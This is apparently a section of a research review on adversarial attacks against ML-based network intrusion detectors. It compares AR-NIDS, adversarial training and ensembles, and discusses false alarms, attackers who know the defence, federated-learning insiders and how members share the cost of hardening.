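*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, September 2026) compares three defences on the same traffic. The first combines ordinary models by voting or by training another model on their outputs. The second retrains individual models with the third label. The last, part of AR-NIDS, retrains an ensemble of LightGBM models with that label. The table gives the share of altered malicious flows that each defence labelled normal. CW∞ is the version of the Carlini and Wagner attack that limits the largest change to any feature.

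| Defence | All eight attacks | PGD | FGSM | CW∞ | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combinations of ordinary models | 52–60% | 98% | 95% | 9% | not given |
| Adversarially trained models | 25% | 5% | 3% | 39% | 44% |
| AR-NIDS ensemble | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Without any defence, the average was about 56%. Combining ordinary models therefore barely helped on average, although it worked well against CW∞. Adversarial training worked well against the attacks that the combinations missed, but less well against CW∞. The AR-NIDS ensemble failed only against ZOO, on about a quarter of the flows.

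These tests favoured the trained defences because the training and test examples came from the same eight attacks, with the same settings and surrogate, and the attacker did not know about the defence. The second stage of AR-NIDS, which identifies the attack method behind each adversarial flow, was 97% accurate overall and almost perfect for PGD, FGSM, DeepFool and ZOO. The methods must therefore leave distinctive marks, and the ensemble may have learned to recognise those marks rather than the malicious traffic itself.

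Some of the marks might not occur in any real packet capture. For example, an altered flow might have 20.4 packets. A detector that learned to reject fractional packet counts would score well in this test but be useless against altered packets. Alatawi acknowledges that the results concern features rather than packets and apply only to the attacks tested.

### Legitimate traffic that looks adversarial

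The harm from rejecting a benign flow depends on what the detector does with rejected flows. If it blocks them, a legitimate connection fails, and retrying may not help because the same program will probably produce similar traffic and get the same label. If the detector only raises an alarm, the connection survives but an analyst has to investigate the alarm. In AR-NIDS, the second stage would then mislead the analyst, because it labels every flow it receives as one of eight attack methods, even a benign flow sent to it by mistake.

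The AR-NIDS ensemble had a balanced accuracy and an F1-score of 0.98 across the three labels. Given those scores and the class sizes, it could have mislabelled up to about 2% of benign flows. At a million benign connections a day, that would mean up to about 20,000 blocked connections or extra alarms. The actual rate may be much lower, but a defender would need to know it before letting the system block traffic.

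A cautious owner could block flows labelled malicious and send those labelled adversarial for slower checks, such as packet inspection. This would avoid blocking some legitimate users, but an altered attack would continue during the checks.

### Attackers who know the defence

An attacker who expects the target to have a third label, for adversarial inputs, can train a surrogate that has one too. Suppose the target gives an ordinary transferred example a score of 0.25 for normal, 0.05 for malicious and 0.70 for adversarial. It rejects the flow even though the malicious score is very low. A different alteration might score 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. Its malicious score is higher, but the flow passes because normal has the highest score. The tests of Detect & Reject and AR-NIDS used examples made on surrogates without the third label, so they don't show how often an attacker could find alterations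 that pass this way.

The closest recent test on traffic is by Singh and colleagues, described in the previous section. In that test, an adversarially trained system resisted attacks better than plain FedAvg. The attacks appear to have used the defended model's own gradients, which is a harder test than replaying examples made on an undefended surrogate. However, the study covers adversarial training rather than rejection.

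### Why filters for updates miss this attacker

Krum and similar rules protect training by identifying client updates that differ from the rest. Suppose four honest clients return values of 0.30, 0.31, 0.29 and 0.32 for one weight. A poisoner who returns −2.0 stands out, but an insider who intends to evade the detector later has no reason to return an unusual value. The insider trains honestly and returns 0.30, which Krum might even select as the most typical update.

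The attack happens after training. The insider alters traffic on its own machine and sends it to another member, so the traffic never passes through the server that filters updates. Kim and colleagues point out that neither the server nor the other clients can detect such an attack during training.

Filtering out unusual updates could weaken defences that rely on differences between clients' models. A factory with unusual but legitimate traffic may send unusual updates, and discarding them leaves it with a model closer to everyone else's. Standard filters also assume a single global model. Kim and colleagues note that these filters may not work with FedEM or pFedDef, where the server averages several components, and that without filters both methods may be vulnerable to clients who send very large, noisy updates.

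Adversarial training also gives some protection against poisoned training data. When 10 of 40 clients scrambled their training labels, the adversarially trained versions of FedAvg and FedEM withstood it better than the ordinary versions. A federation facing both poisoning and adversarial examples would still need to check client updates as well as harden its models.

### Who pays for safety

Organisations share a detector because each expects it to find more attacks than one trained alone. But sharing more also makes each member's model more useful for attacking the others. How much accuracy a member should give up to make its model differ from the others depends on how often an insider is likely to attack.

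Suppose a shared detector misses 5% of ordinary attacks and every attack altered by an insider. A member that retrains its copy on local traffic misses 10% of ordinary attacks but only 60% of the altered ones. If q is the altered share of its malicious traffic, the two detectors miss

shared: 0.05 · (1 − q) + q,

retrained: 0.10 · (1 − q) + 0.60 · q.

The two are equal when q is about 11%. If all attacks do equal harm, the member is safer with the shared model below that value. A hospital that feared one devastating attack from a hostile member might retrain anyway.

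Average accuracy can hide large differences between clients. On CelebA, pFedDef and adversarially trained FedAvg were both 78% accurate on unaltered images, but the standard deviation between clients was 22 percentage points under pFedDef and 8 under FedAvg. Some clients must therefore have done considerably worse than average under pFedDef's personalisation. In a group of companies, those that did worse would have reason to object even if the group's average accuracy did not fall.

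A member that skips adversarial training saves computation but still receives a model partly hardened by the others, so each member has an incentive to leave the work to someone else. pFedDef redistributes the work so that members with spare capacity do more of it. Those members may accept this if a weakly trained partner makes their own detector easier to fool, but they would probably want some say over how much they contribute.

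A member can retrain its model locally without any such agreement. It does the computation, accepts any loss of accuracy and gets the protection, while the others keep the shared model. The same applies if a member runs a second, privately trained detector beside the shared one and raises an alarm when either does, but it then has to deal with false alarms from both.
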